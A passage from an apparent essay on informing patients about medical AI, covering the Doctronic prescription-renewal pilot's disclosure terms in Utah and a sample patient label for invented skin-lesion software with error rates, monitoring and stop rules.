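None of these formats is written mainly for patients. For them, the terms of Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy are a useful example, because in the pilot's later stages physicians no longer check the system's output beforehand.

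Before a patient discusses a renewal with the software, Doctronic must give them its name and contact details, tell them they are interacting with generative AI, and describe exactly how it will use and share their data. It must also explain how they can complain to the state. The notice must be clear and conspicuous, and the patient must acknowledge it before continuing. In the agreement, Doctronic also agrees to obtain the patient's consent and let them ask for a physician's review at any point.

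These are good terms, especially the right to a physician. But the disclosure clause entitles patients only to learn that AI is involved, not to see a failure rate or even an agreement rate. Doctronic sends agreement rates to the state every month and has to report complaints and any harm it learns of, which is much of the information a patient might want.

The clause also doesn't distinguish between the pilot's stages, so a patient whose renewal a physician will approve first could get the same notice as one whose renewal goes straight to the pharmacy. Doctronic could add this to the second patient's notice: "No doctor will check this renewal before your pharmacy receives it. When doctors checked earlier renewals that the AI recommended, they wanted more information in about 9 out of 100. You can ask for a doctor now."

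The notice could put some people off, and a patient who stops taking a blood-pressure drug may be worse off than one who gets an imperfect renewal. The notice would be fairer if it also gave the rate at which doctors renew prescriptions inappropriately in ordinary practice. If nobody has measured that rate, the notice should include that fact. The case for disclosure is stronger for software than for doctors, who don't usually tell patients their own failure rates. A patient can question a doctor who seems unsure, and most people probably assume that someone qualified has looked at their case. When nobody qualified has, the patient needs more information than usual.

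### A sample label

The following one-page label is for an invented product at an invented hospital. It uses the results of the audit described at the start of this section.

| **Skin-lesion software, version 4.2** | **Northfield Hospital, updated 1 December 2026** |
|---|---|
| **What it does** | It assesses photographs of moles and other marks on the skin. It can send you home without a doctor looking at them. |
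| **How often it misses cancer** | Of every 1,000 people it sends home, about 3 have a cancer that it missed. The true number could be as high as 9. |
| **If you have been sent home** | Come back if the mark grows, bleeds or changes colour, even if the software called it harmless. |
| **Your choice** | You can ask for a dermatologist instead. The current wait is six weeks. |
| **Who it is not for** | Children, and marks under nails or on the lips. A doctor checks every result for people with brown or black skin, because we have too few results to know how well the software works for them. |
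| **Results before release** | In a silent trial here, it missed 12 of 300 cancers, or 4 in 100 (could be as high as 7). Dermatologists looking at the same photographs missed 15. |
| **Use since release** | From March to October 2026, it assessed 8,000 people. It sent 4,800 home and 3,200 to a dermatologist. About 1 in 7 of those it sent to a dermatologist had cancer. |
| **Checks since release** | Dermatologists re-examined a random 1,000 of the 4,800 people sent home and found 3 missed cancers. None was a melanoma, but the true rate for melanoma could be as high as 4 in 1,000. |
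| **Alarms and changes** | One alarm, in July: a faulty camera at one clinic. Doctors checked every result there for three weeks while we replaced it. No change to the software since release. |
| **What we don't know** | Some cancers may not have been visible when we re-examined people. We will check cancer registry records in 2027. |
| **When we will stop** | Doctors will check every result again if missed cancers exceed our limit or the software changes. |
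| **Questions or mistakes** | Contact the hospital's AI safety lead, who can suspend the software. |

The first five rows are for patients, and a hospital could print only those on the discharge letter. Clinicians also need the rows on who the software is not for and on recent alarms. The buyer needs every row and the full counts.

The label's estimate covers everyone sent home, not just the three people whose cancers the reviewers found. At 3 in 1,000, about 14 of the 4,800 people sent home had a missed cancer, and at the upper limit about 42 did. The hospital can contact the three it knows about but can't identify the others, so the label puts the advice on when to come back near the top.

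Before using the label, the hospital should give it to a few dozen patients and ask them how many of 1,000 people sent home have a missed cancer, and whether a doctor will look at their photographs. If many answer "none" to the first question or "yes" to the second, the hospital needs to rewrite the label, even if every number on it is correct.
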